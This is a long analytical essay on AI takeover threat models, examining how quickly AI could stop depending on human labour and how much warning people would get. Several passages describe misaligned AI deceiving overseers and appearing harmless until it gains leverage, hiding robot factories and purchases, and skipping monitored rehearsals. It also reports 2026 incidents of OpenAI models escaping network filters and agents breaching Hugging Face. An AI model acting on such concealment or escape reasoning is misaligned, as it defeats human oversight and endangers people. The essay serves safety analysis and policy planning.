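Cotra and Lee disagree about this route mainly because they disagree about how fast a system much more intelligent than people could discover radically new technology. Cotra suggests that AI could become self-sufficient by "leapfrogging" robots. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biological laboratories until they produce small, self-copying, partly biological machines. She doesn't say how likely this is, but finds it hard to argue that it is very unlikely.

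Lee does not rule it out either, and thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to do it. But he thinks it might require a new paradigm that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are far from making a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. A hand that heals when it is cut may likewise need technology very different from steel and plastic.

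Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes making such disagreements more precise by defining a technology, specifying the number, speed and abilities of the AIs and the equipment they control, and then estimating how long they would take to develop it. For self-copying machines, the most valuable part would be a list of the experiments that an AI could not skip. Until someone makes that list, both Cotra's refusal to assign a very low probability and Lee's expectation of a long delay seem reasonable. The work at CBN makes molecular manufacturing look more feasible than it did in 2023, but does not show that it is close.

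### Watching the laboratories

If growth takes days, people would have to notice the research that comes before it. titotal thinks we would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping an attempt if we looked for one. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI needs a few weeks to obtain its DNA and the first machines take a few days to multiply. It calls the laboratories that make DNA to order a weak point in the AI's plan, because people could shut them down.

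Each route would leave different traces. An AI working on molecular manufacturing would need vacuum chambers, microscopes cooled to very low temperatures and unusual molecules, which few laboratories use. An AI working on organisms would need only DNA, common chemicals and equipment found in thousands of laboratories, so its orders would be much harder to pick out. Many DNA suppliers compare orders with the genes of known pathogens and toxins, but DNA encoding a part for an entirely new machine might resemble none of them. A compact factory would need a workshop full of machine tools, which its owner might show openly to visitors.

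The number of experiments affects both how long the research would take and how visible it would be. A programme that needed 1,000 weekly rounds would take 19 years and involve staff, suppliers, failed prototypes and probably competitors. One that needed ten rounds would take ten weeks, and it might look to its suppliers like any other small biotechnology company.

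## Whether gradual AI progress means a gradual loss of dependence

A self-copying machine would be a leap in technology, and many researchers doubt that AI will advance by leaps. Their view suggests a reassuring argument about dependence, which has three premises:

- AI's abilities grow without sudden jumps.
- AI's dependence on people falls in step with those abilities.
- People can see it falling.

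If all of these are true, AI systems will need people a little less each year, and everyone will be able to see the change. Researchers have argued about jumps in AI ability since at least 2008, but they have said much less about whether dependence on people would fall as gradually or as suddenly as ability rises.

### Slightly worse versions come first

Researchers call the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one the "takeoff". The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days, according to AI Impacts. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) instead suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by about 3 per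 cent a year and takes about 25 years to double. In a slow takeoff, growth would average about 19 per cent a year for four years before it reached 100 per cent.

Christiano expects gradual progress because people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing before they can build the thing itself. Ships, computers and chess programs all improved this way, though Christiano counts nuclear weapons as a major exception. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that speed matters for safety because in a slow takeoff, people would notice that something enormous was happening while they still had time to test weaker systems and involve governments.

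In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that they have a proportionate effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but the prototypes were not slightly slower aeroplanes. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, yet they have not got 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. He expects world output to stay on its usual trend until an AI ends the world abruptly.

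Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so a small change could release much unused ability. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years before remembering to open a sales department. Christiano argues that AI companies would find such easy improvements early, because they do select their systems for usefulness.

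This reply is good on AI's usefulness but less convincing on its dependence on humans. Companies try to cut costs, usually in one plant at a time, and none is trying to build an AI population that could survive without people. By Christiano's own reasoning, a quality that nobody is selecting for can change very quickly as a side effect of something else. Cutting labour costs does push towards independence, so the change would not be entirely accidental, but nothing ensures that dependence falls in proportion to labour costs.

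Byrnes doubts that AI's abilities will grow smoothly. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a future, more brain-like kind of AI might go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with at most 30 person-years of research. A team of 60 could do that in six months, before any company had put the new AI to work. Byrnes admits that his view is unusual and that language models have developed very differently. Their steady progress is weak evidence against him, since he is predicting what a different technology would do.

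### Steep without a jump

Progress can be quick even if Byrnes is wrong. Matthew Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows past trends, with no single project suddenly leaping far ahead of the others. His example is software that generates pictures of faces, which improved in small steps but went from crude black-and-white images in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018.

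Barnett prefers "continuous" to "slow" for this reason. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* goes further and suggests that a smooth takeoff would probably finish at an earlier date. If progress is smooth, AI systems start helping to improve AI earlier, whereas with a late breakthrough most of that help comes at the end.

In the comments on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano gave an example in which AI can substitute for people in any kind of work and AI output triples every year. The table starts when AI produces about 1 per cent as much as people do, and holds human output constant.

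| Year | AI output, if human output is 1 | AI's share of all output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 75% | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in the fifth year. The scenario therefore barely qualifies as a slow takeoff, even though AI grows from 1 per cent of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years. Anyone who waited for growth to reach 20 per cent before taking the change seriously would have two years left before output was doubling annually.

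In the same comments, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. Most of the increase was for cases close to his dividing line. He still gave a probability of less than 10 per cent to a transformation that came almost from nowhere. He also expects people and AI to produce more together than separately for some time, which would make growth slower than in the table. Weak links would also slow growth.

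Davidson's earlier forecast for the research funder Open Philanthropy is similarly steep. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden steps. The forecast counts jobs that AI would be clever enough to do, including those, such as plumbing, that it couldn't do until someone connected it to a robot body.

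A steep rise in AI's abilities could also remove the stages of partial automation that would make the loss of dependence look gradual. A company often needs years to reorganise work around a machine that can do only some of a worker's tasks. If a machine that can do the whole job is likely to arrive within two years, the company might reasonably wait for it. The job would then appear untouched by automation until the company automated all of it.

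### One hundred remaining tasks

Suppose AI systems need people for 100 essential tasks today and will need them for none in ten years. How suddenly their dependence ends then depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

If AI depends on humans for 100 tasks and masters ten of them every year, it masters the last five over the final six months. But AI's ability might double every year instead. If the tasks range evenly in difficulty from 1 to 100 and AI's ability reaches 100 in the tenth year, it masters only about three tasks in the first five years and 50 in the last year. All 100 tasks might also depend on one general skill, such as handling unfamiliar objects as deftly as a person. AI could then master them all with a single software release.

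| How AI masters the tasks | Tasks left after 5 years | Tasks left after 9 years | Time taken by the last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | 50 | 10 | 6 months |
| Ability doubles every year | 97 | 50 | 27 days |
| One skill unlocks them all | 100 | 100 | One release |

In the middle row, ability doubles at regular intervals, without any jump. Yet someone who checked after five years and extrapolated in a straight line would expect people to remain necessary for another 150 years or more.

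AI systems could also pass the break before they master the last task. If they could learn the ten hardest tasks in time after losing human help, they would pass the break a year early in the first row and about eight weeks early in the second. In the last row, they could pass it early only by putting off every task, which is impossible if one of those tasks is keeping the power on.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Jones and Tonetti's history of automation resembles the first, because specialised machines took over a few tasks at a time. Yudkowsky's best evidence for the last row is the human brain. It evolved among people who chipped stone tools and tried to outwit each other, but it can also design nuclear power stations, without having evolved separately for metallurgy, chemistry and physics.

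### From under 1 per cent to 70

ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test, provides recent evidence that AI can acquire a general ability quickly. ARC Prize (2026) launched the test on 25 March. It puts an AI into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the AI has to explore, work out how each game works, decide what to aim for and plan its moves. People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored under 1 per cent at launch.

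| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Best model at launch | Under 1% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on the standard setup |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% on the standard setup |

When ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced the score of 1.5 per cent, the record had risen by about one percentage point in ten weeks. It passed 60 per cent three months later. At the earlier pace, that would have taken more than ten years. Even someone who thought the record had tripled since March, and would keep tripling every ten weeks, would have expected it to take nearly eight months.

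ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model's result a step change. By Barnett's definition it was hardly a jump, because other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) shows another company's model passed 70 per cent 26 days later. A change can therefore be too fast to predict by extrapolation even when no company gets far ahead.

The models' improvement also resembles the last row of the task table. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. GPT-6 Astra, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

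Progress on a related test would not have given much warning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 84 and 82 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, but 72 and 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this difference may come from how the models were set up, because ARC Prize lists each model's best result.

A model's setup can greatly affect its performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with these settings. The model itself was unchanged, so its earlier score had greatly understated what it could do. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra similarly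 reached 100 per cent only with a special setup.

AI may not improve as suddenly at physical work. ARC Prize points out that its games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. A mistake in a chip plant can also ruin months of work, whereas one in a game wastes only a turn. A full test run of GPT-6 Astra cost less than $20,000, about the price of one cheap humanoid robot. However good the software becomes, it can't strengthen a robot's hand or put robots in a power station that has none.

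Still, GPT-6 Astra's efficiency could matter for robots, because an AI that can understand an unfamiliar situation after a few attempts needs less physical practice, which is slow and expensive. If that skill transfers from games to machines, one update could suddenly improve many existing robots. It is therefore much safer to assume smooth progress in building and installing machines than in learning to use them.

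### Growth and control

Christiano measures a takeoff by world output. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that people could pass his point of no return years before growth accelerates. Speeding up the world economy requires new products, new factories and AI cheap enough to replace workers, but taking control of a government might require just one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival states might also keep their best AI out of the market, so it would hardly affect output.

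He adds that if AI's important skills arrive together, AI will go quickly from doing very little to doing almost everything, and there may be no period of moderately fast growth to serve as a warning. If they arrive separately, the skills needed to seize power could come before or after those needed to speed up the economy.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output did not grow much faster until the Industrial Revolution. Christiano objected in the comments that European growth was already remarkable by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.4 per cent a year between 1500 and 1700, several times the usual rate in earlier history. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, but he still considered a gap between growth and control plausible.

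Output is an even worse guide to dependence. It could grow tenfold while AI systems directed human workers and still needed every one of them. Conversely, the preparations that brought AI systems close to no longer needing humans might barely affect output. In an earlier example, an AI population needed about 780,000 robots to start rebuilding industry on its own. At $100,000 each, the robots would cost $78 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of annual world output.

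Christiano (2019) thinks people could lose control suddenly after a gradual takeoff. In *What failure looks like*, he imagines that training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. While they are weak, the best way for them to gain influence is to be useful and appear harmless, so companies and governments give them more responsibility. Eventually so much depends on these systems that people could not recover if many of them failed at once, and the systems then have less reason to cooperate.

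A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off the collapse. Some automated systems would start to misbehave, creating conditions that others were not trained for, and the failures would spread. *What failure looks like* describes this as a "rapid phase transition". Similarly, an army can grow a little stronger every month for years, but a coup can remove the president in a day.

In this scenario people come to depend on AI, and the AI systems might still need human workers after taking control. It therefore shows a sudden loss of control, which may or may not coincide with the end of AI's dependence on people. But an AI that needed people to run its power stations would have a similar reason to cooperate until that dependence ended, so people who judged the danger by its behaviour would notice a change only afterwards.

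Barnett is more hopeful because, in a continuous takeoff, each new system is only slightly more capable than the ones people can use to monitor it, so people could deal with misbehaviour as it appeared. One reader of *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* objected that a system too weak to win would have no reason to rebel and might wait. Another pointed out that each company would earn a great deal by using more such systems while increasing the overall danger only slightly, so the systems' combined power could pass a threshold that nobody could identify in advance. Barnett answered that some systems would probably rebel too early and fail, and that people would learn from these failures.

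People might learn less from the failures than Christiano hopes. He notes that if people are good at fixing small problems early, they may never see a medium-sized one. They might then take a series of minor faults, all quickly fixed, as evidence that automation was safe.

### Able to run the chain, but not in charge of it

Even perfect measurements of AI's abilities would not show how much AI systems still depended on people because, as Cotra points out, AI might be able to run its own supply chain before companies put it in charge.

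This gap provides less protection when it comes from the law than when it comes from missing equipment. Suppose two power stations each have a full human staff. The first already has robots that could do the work, and keeps its staff only because the law requires human operators. An AI that no longer obeyed the law could take over the same day. The second has no robots, so the AI would have to build some or bring them from elsewhere, which might take months or years.

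Cotra expects competition to close such gaps quickly, because companies that automated could work faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies already automate as much of their research as they can, and could buy or replace suppliers that moved too slowly. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the chain, which would make their successors easier to install.

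If Cotra is right, AI's dependence on humans would fall shortly after its abilities grow, much as the optimistic argument assumes. She does not find this comforting, because it is part of why she expects self-sufficient AI so soon.

OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 supports her view for software. Competition led it to uncover a large unused ability in GPT-5.6, and it published the improved settings 20 days after the model's official score. But OpenAI had to change only two settings, whereas putting robots in charge of a mine takes equipment, construction and permits.

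Cotra's reasons also apply better to AI companies than to the rest of the chain. Mines and electricity companies are often cautious, heavily regulated or both, and people still need to automate every essential stage. Globaia's map of the AI industry has 109 stages. If each had a 95 per cent chance of full automation within two years, and the delays were independent, the chance that all of them would be fully automated by then would be about 0.4 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent. The delays would not be independent, because one good general-purpose robot could automate many stages at once. But a single slow industry could still keep AI systems dependent for years after most of the chain had automated.

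Competition puts the least pressure on companies to replace their last few workers. A company that replaces 950 of its 1,000 employees saves a lot of money, but replacing the last 50 would save far less, and they may be the ones who handle rare emergencies. The company could reasonably keep them for decades. Competition might therefore lead companies to automate almost everything except the tasks that determine whether AI systems could survive alone.

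If the machines for those tasks were already in place, the remaining workers would offer little protection. Slow adoption could make the end of dependence more abrupt, because rules and habits would keep a growing amount of ability out of use, and an AI could ignore them. Fast adoption would end people's leverage sooner, but people would learn more about what the machines could do by seeing them at work.

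Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common, AI systems do most of the research, and people still do a few jobs. Nobody would be sure how irreplaceable those people were. A company could test this at one plant by sending everyone home for a month and recording what broke. Testing the whole supply chain would be much harder, because a power station that runs well without its own staff may still depend on a repair crew from another company, which may in turn depend on a factory in another country.

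## How much warning people would get

A company could remove all staff from its power station for a month and still may not learn whether the station needs people elsewhere. Governments would have to judge AI's dependence from rougher signs, which differ by route. The table gives rough estimates for the earlier example, in which the AI systems' chips would last six years and the systems would need about 780,000 capable robots on the day they lost human help.

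| Route | First visible sign | How easily an AI could hide it | Time from sign to break | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot build-up | 50,000 robots doing whole jobs in mines, factories and power stations | Hard to hide, but easy to welcome | About 3 to 8 years | Limit robot numbers, keep trained human crews, fit switches that software cannot override |
| Seizing robots and plants | Break-ins at factories, or companies putting AI in charge of them | Stolen access is easy to hide until the AI uses it | Minutes to days, if capable mobile robots are already on site | Cut the power, plant by plant |
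| Living off existing hardware | Nothing that differs from ordinary investment | Nothing to hide | Possibly none | Keep power and repair work in human hands, or shut down data centres |
| A leap in manufacturing | Unusual laboratory orders and experiments | Easy in biology, harder for work with single atoms | 10 weeks to 19 years from the first experiments, but 17 days once machines that double daily weigh 100 tonnes | Close the laboratories early on, and very little later |

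In the first row, 50,000 robots are four doublings short of 780,000. That takes eight years if the number doubles every two years, four if it doubles every year, and just under three if the first doubling takes a year and costs halve every three doublings.

The sign in that row has not appeared yet, because most of the robots made in 2026 cannot do a whole job. If better software makes them capable, the number already in service could by then be far above 50,000. IDC's forecast implies that manufacturers will have shipped roughly a million humanoids by the end of 2030. If a software update made them all as useful as workers, there would be no doublings left to wait for, and the warning in the first row could shrink from years to almost nothing.

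One route can also shorten the warning people get from another. If companies had bought newer chips that would last eight years instead of six, the AI could start with about 195,000 robots instead of 780,000, so people would have two fewer doublings in the number of robots as warning.

### Would an AI have to practise first?

Heninger argues in the essay for AI Impacts that a careful AI would practise making chips and repairing power lines before it turned on people, and that people would notice. This is the best reason to expect a clear warning sign. People might even ask an AI to prove it could recreate itself, for example by designing self-copying spacecraft, which Heninger calls an obviously dangerous request.

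One reader complained that the essay never considers how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious ways of reducing them. The easiest is through ordinary business, because companies will pay for many of the tests that Heninger expects to alarm people. A chipmaker whose plant ran for a month without staff would probably announce it to investors. A later system could use the plant's records even if the AI running it had no hostile plan. A request to recreate the whole supply chain is easy to recognise as dangerous, but a hundred companies might each ask an AI to run one stage of it without any of those requests standing out.

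An AI could also test the stages separately or in simulation. Electricity companies prepare this way for a black start, the procedure for restarting a grid that has lost all power. They test individual generators and train staff on simulators because they cannot shut down a national grid for practice. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day of their blackout in April 2025, so a plan that people have tested only in parts can work. But Spain could draw on electricity from France and Morocco, and Spain and Portugal both had experienced crews to deal with surprises. An AI population without people would have neither outside electricity nor experienced crews. Simulation would also help less in chipmaking, where only the engineers who use some of the important settings know them.

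Heninger's argument also depends on how much risk the AI will accept. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if it acts without a rehearsal and 90 per cent if it rehearses everything first. If people have a one-in-three chance of catching and stopping the rehearsal, the AI's overall chance with a rehearsal is 0.9 × 2/3, or 60 per cent, the same as without one. If people's chance of stopping it is any higher, the AI does better not to rehearse. Careful monitoring could therefore lead the AI to skip the rehearsal that people were watching for as a warning.

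An AI in that position might wait, which would give people more time, or it might gamble. Waiting is less attractive to an AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it within months. Heninger is probably right that a patient AI would want evidence before acting, but that evidence could come from tests that didn't worry anyone, and an impatient AI might act without it.

### Hiding an industry

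An AI could also try to rehearse in secret, or secretly build what it needed. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin imagines a world without tiny self-copying machines or extreme superintelligence. An AI gains power in one country, perhaps by advising a politician who wins an election or by staging a coup, and rules through people it controls. Robots there build more robots, largely underground. Turchin thinks this might take about a year and that chip plants would be the main difficulty.

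Turchin accepts that the plan would be risky for the AI. Other countries would attack if they found out, and the AI would be most vulnerable during construction. It might hack foreign governments to delay discovery. Turchin also expects the hidden industry to need to grow to about the size of the world economy, and admits that "hiding it could be difficult". If the country started with 1 per cent of world output and had to reach that size within the year, its economy would have to double about every eight weeks, far faster than any ordinary industry has grown.

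But an AI would need much less than a second world economy to pass the break. The next table gives estimates of how conspicuous a hidden robot industry would be at different sizes. The estimates assume that each robot costs $100,000 and that its whole supply chain uses about a third of a kilowatt-hour of electricity per dollar of value, roughly the average for American manufacturing.

| Robots made in a year | Value | Average electricity use | Compared with humanoid shipments in 2026 |
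|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | 4 megawatts | 2% |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | 40 megawatts | 20% |
| 100,000 | $10 billion | 400 megawatts | Twice as many |
| 780,000 | $78 billion | 3,000 megawatts | 16 times as many |

A factory that uses 4 megawatts is unremarkable, and one that uses 40 is large. At 400 megawatts the industry would need a sizeable power station, and at 3,000 it would need about three nuclear reactors. Nearly all the electricity a factory uses becomes heat. Burying the factory would not hide that heat, because it would still have to leave through vents or cooling water. Satellites with infrared cameras could look for it.

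Heat and power lines show that a facility exists, but not what it does. The largest AI data centres already use about 1,000 megawatts, so a company could add a 40-megawatt robot workshop to one without changing the electricity bill much. Purchases would probably attract attention sooner. A new customer buying enough precision gears and hand motors for 10,000 humanoids would be ordering on the scale of a major manufacturer, and its suppliers would want to know who it was.

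Intermediaries could hide who the real customer is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive told Congress he had been unaware that his company's chips were being diverted to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier statement that Nvidia had counted every chip it sent to China. Purchases of robot gears could be easier to hide, because few governments monitor them at all, while AI chips are among the most closely watched products.

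A government can hide a large project from the public. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most Americans learned of it only when the first atomic bomb fell on Japan. Soviet spies had known for years because some of the workers talked. A site run by robots would have far fewer people who could leak information about it.

It therefore seems plausible that an AI with human help could hide about 10,000 robots inside legitimate businesses, and unlikely that it could hide hundreds of thousands from every foreign government. These limits are guesses, but the warning time that follows from them is simple to calculate:

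warning time = doubling time × log₂(robots needed ÷ robots hidden)

If the AI can hide 10,000 robots and needs 780,000, the last 6.3 doublings have to happen in view. Those doublings take more than six years if the number doubles every year, about nine months if every six weeks, and six days if daily. Each time the AI doubles the number it can hide, people lose one doubling time of warning. Concealment alone therefore does not make the ordinary robot route sudden, but it becomes dangerous when the hidden machines multiply fast or when the AI can add them to a large fleet that people already use.

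In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, the AI needs hardly any hidden factories, because people think the factories they see are for them. The American government uses superintelligent AI to industrialise quickly and manufacture robots. The AI deceives the people in charge about its goals, and once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. Cotra cites the scenario as an example of AI systems manipulating people into providing what the systems need.

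### What to count

If people will see the build-up without knowing what it means, they need measurements that show how close AI's dependence on humans is to ending. Cotra and Lee discussed which measurements would change their forecasts over the next two or three years.

Cotra most wants a map of the AI production chain, which does not yet exist. She would use it to track how many people the chain needs. She and Lee suppose that the number is in the tens of millions today, and she wants to know whether it falls to a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. If it started at 30 million and halved every year, it would fall below a million after about five years and below 1,000 after fifteen. A steady decline like that would give people plenty of warning, but no one is measuring the number, and one good general-purpose robot could make it fall much faster.

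The number of humanoid robots is the best measured of the indicators. Several research firms count shipments at least twice a year, though the highest count for the first half of 2026 was nearly double the lowest. If the total doubles every year, an error of that size shifts the estimated date of reaching any given total by less than a year. The firms also estimate where the robots go, but not how many could work for a month without human help, which matters more for AI's dependence on humans.

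Lee calls humanoids a "canary in the coal mine" because he expects specialised machines to keep needing people beside them. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. If humanoids could take over a growing share of jobs without workplaces being redesigned, he could imagine that share reaching 100 per cent after a decade or so. Cotra thinks specialised machines could also remove much of the need for people, so she would not rely only on counting humanoids.

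Lee would also watch robots' repair costs and working life, which are harder to find out. Manufacturers and their customers must have some records, but nobody publishes regular figures showing whether a robot typically lasts a week or three years between major repairs. A government could require manufacturers to report these figures, as many already require airlines to report aircraft faults.

Cotra would like to see a graph of how robot hands improve. There are currently impressive demonstrations and separate laboratory tests, but no standard yearly measure. She also asks whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, hands are poor today mainly because good ones are not profitable, and an AI company or a government could develop good ones whenever it chose to spend the money. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, people can expect more warning, because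 the research would take time and probably produce some weaker hands first.

The indicators closest to the AI supply chain are the least visible. Cotra suggests finding out how physically automated TSMC and the power industry are, and which steps people still do. TSMC has good commercial reasons to keep this information secret. Power companies in many countries report their staff numbers, but a staff of 200 could mean that a station needs 200 people or that its owner could automate some of their jobs but has not yet done so.

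Robot shipments are the easiest indicator for people to follow, but a software advance or a seizure would leave them unchanged. Regular trials of running chip plants and power stations without staff would be a useful addition. An increase in safe running time from two days to two months would reveal more about dependence than another doubling in shipments. The results would also help any AI trying to assess its dependence on humans, so governments might prefer to keep them confidential.

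### When nobody can tell

None of these measurements would give a precise date for the break. In the ambiguous period that Cotra expects, people would find it hard to say when the warning had come. Two officials could read the same figures, and one could conclude that AI still needed the hundreds of technicians at work while the other concluded that they were there out of habit.

The AI systems might also be unsure. By Heninger's reasoning, that uncertainty would discourage them from acting, which would protect people for a while. But the AIs would probably know more than the officials. They would be running the machines, reading the fault reports and directing many of the remaining technicians, so they could learn which calls for help were necessary, while a company might see only that its technicians were busy.

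Waiting until everyone agrees on what a warning sign means would use up the warning time. Governments could instead choose a threshold and a response in advance. The threshold might be the first month in which a major chip plant runs without staff. Governments would sometimes act too early and lose production, but they could debate what crossing the threshold means before it happens, when they have more time.

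### From 35 seconds to 18 months

An incident in 2026 gives some idea of how long people take to respond to misbehaving AI. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in the company's network filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

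OpenAI now has a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop the output even if the system goes down. That is about 250 times faster than the manual stop in September. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice the problem and decide to intervene.

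| Response | Time | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new system halts a model's output | 35 seconds | Someone decides to stop it |
| OpenAI's staff stop the September run by hand | 2.5 hours | Someone acknowledges the alert |
| OpenAI resumes frontier training with tighter controls | 11 days | The model reaches the internet |
| Australian authorities learn that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a government website | About 3 months | The agent does so |
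| Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act take effect | 18 months | Congress passes the act |

Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, but nobody acted on the signs in time to prevent the break-in. The delay in Australia had a different cause. The authorities did not hear about a June incident until September, so they could not respond sooner.

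A quick halt may also leave the underlying problem unsolved. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it added safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

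An earlier restriction at OpenAI mostly shifted computing to other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company moved its Astra model to more secure computers on 7 August because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed, so the total hardly changed. A limit on robots in one country could have a similar result if the factories sold them abroad.

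Laws are slower but can cover every company in a country. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three current bills, but call the 18-month delay its biggest problem. The commerce secretary, though, would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The executive branch can move faster when it chooses to. A White House body called the SI Force has given leading AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

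Suppose Congress took two years to pass a law like the SAFE AI Act and its measures started 18 months later, for a total of three and a half years. If Congress began when 50,000 capable robots were at work and their number doubled every year, the law would take effect about six months before the break. If falling costs sped up the doublings as in the earlier estimate, it would take effect about seven months after the break. Both estimates assume a law that limits robots, but the measures Hashim and colleagues describe apply to AI models and their developers.

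Machines that double every six weeks would double 13 times in the 18 months alone, turning one tonne into about 8,000 tonnes. Only powers that governments already held and had practised using could make a difference at that speed.

Stopping robots is also harder than halting a model in a company's own data centre. OpenAI controls the computers in its research system, so it can stop them all with one decision. Thousands of companies own the world's industrial robots, and each would have to cut the power at its own plants. An AI running on someone else's computers would be out of reach of OpenAI's system.

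### Losing control while AI still needs people

People could lose the ability to respond effectively before the break, which all these comparisons treat as the deadline. To act on a warning, people would need to control their governments, companies and armed forces, and AI systems could take over those institutions while still relying on human workers. Cotra says people should certainly not wait until an AI population is obviously self-sufficient before putting safety measures in place.

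In Turchin's scenario, the AI controls a country before it has built most of its robots. Officials there might receive excellent reports on robot production, but those officials would be working for the AI or its puppets. Other governments could still respond, though they might have to attack a nuclear-armed country.

The more slowly robotics changes, the longer this period of danger could last. Lee told Cotra that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people affordably. He doubts people would put up with this, and hopes they wouldn't. If he is right about the timing, people might have ten more years of warning that AI's dependence on them was ending but not be free to act on it.

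Workers in such a society would still have some power because the AI would depend on them. Grid operators could strike, and chip engineers could sabotage their machines. But tens of millions of workers would find it hard to organise while the AI watched and directed them, and the AI could begin by automating the jobs of those most likely to refuse. The workers' leverage would be greatest at the start, before many people had accepted that humans had lost control.

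Signs that an AI is trying to reduce its need for people may be more useful warnings than signs that it has succeeded. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned model would try to become self-sufficient if it attempted a takeover this year, and watching for those steps. It might copy itself to computers its developers don't control, earn money to rent more, or recruit people to maintain them. Any of these would be a reason to act, even if the first chip plant without human workers were still many years away.
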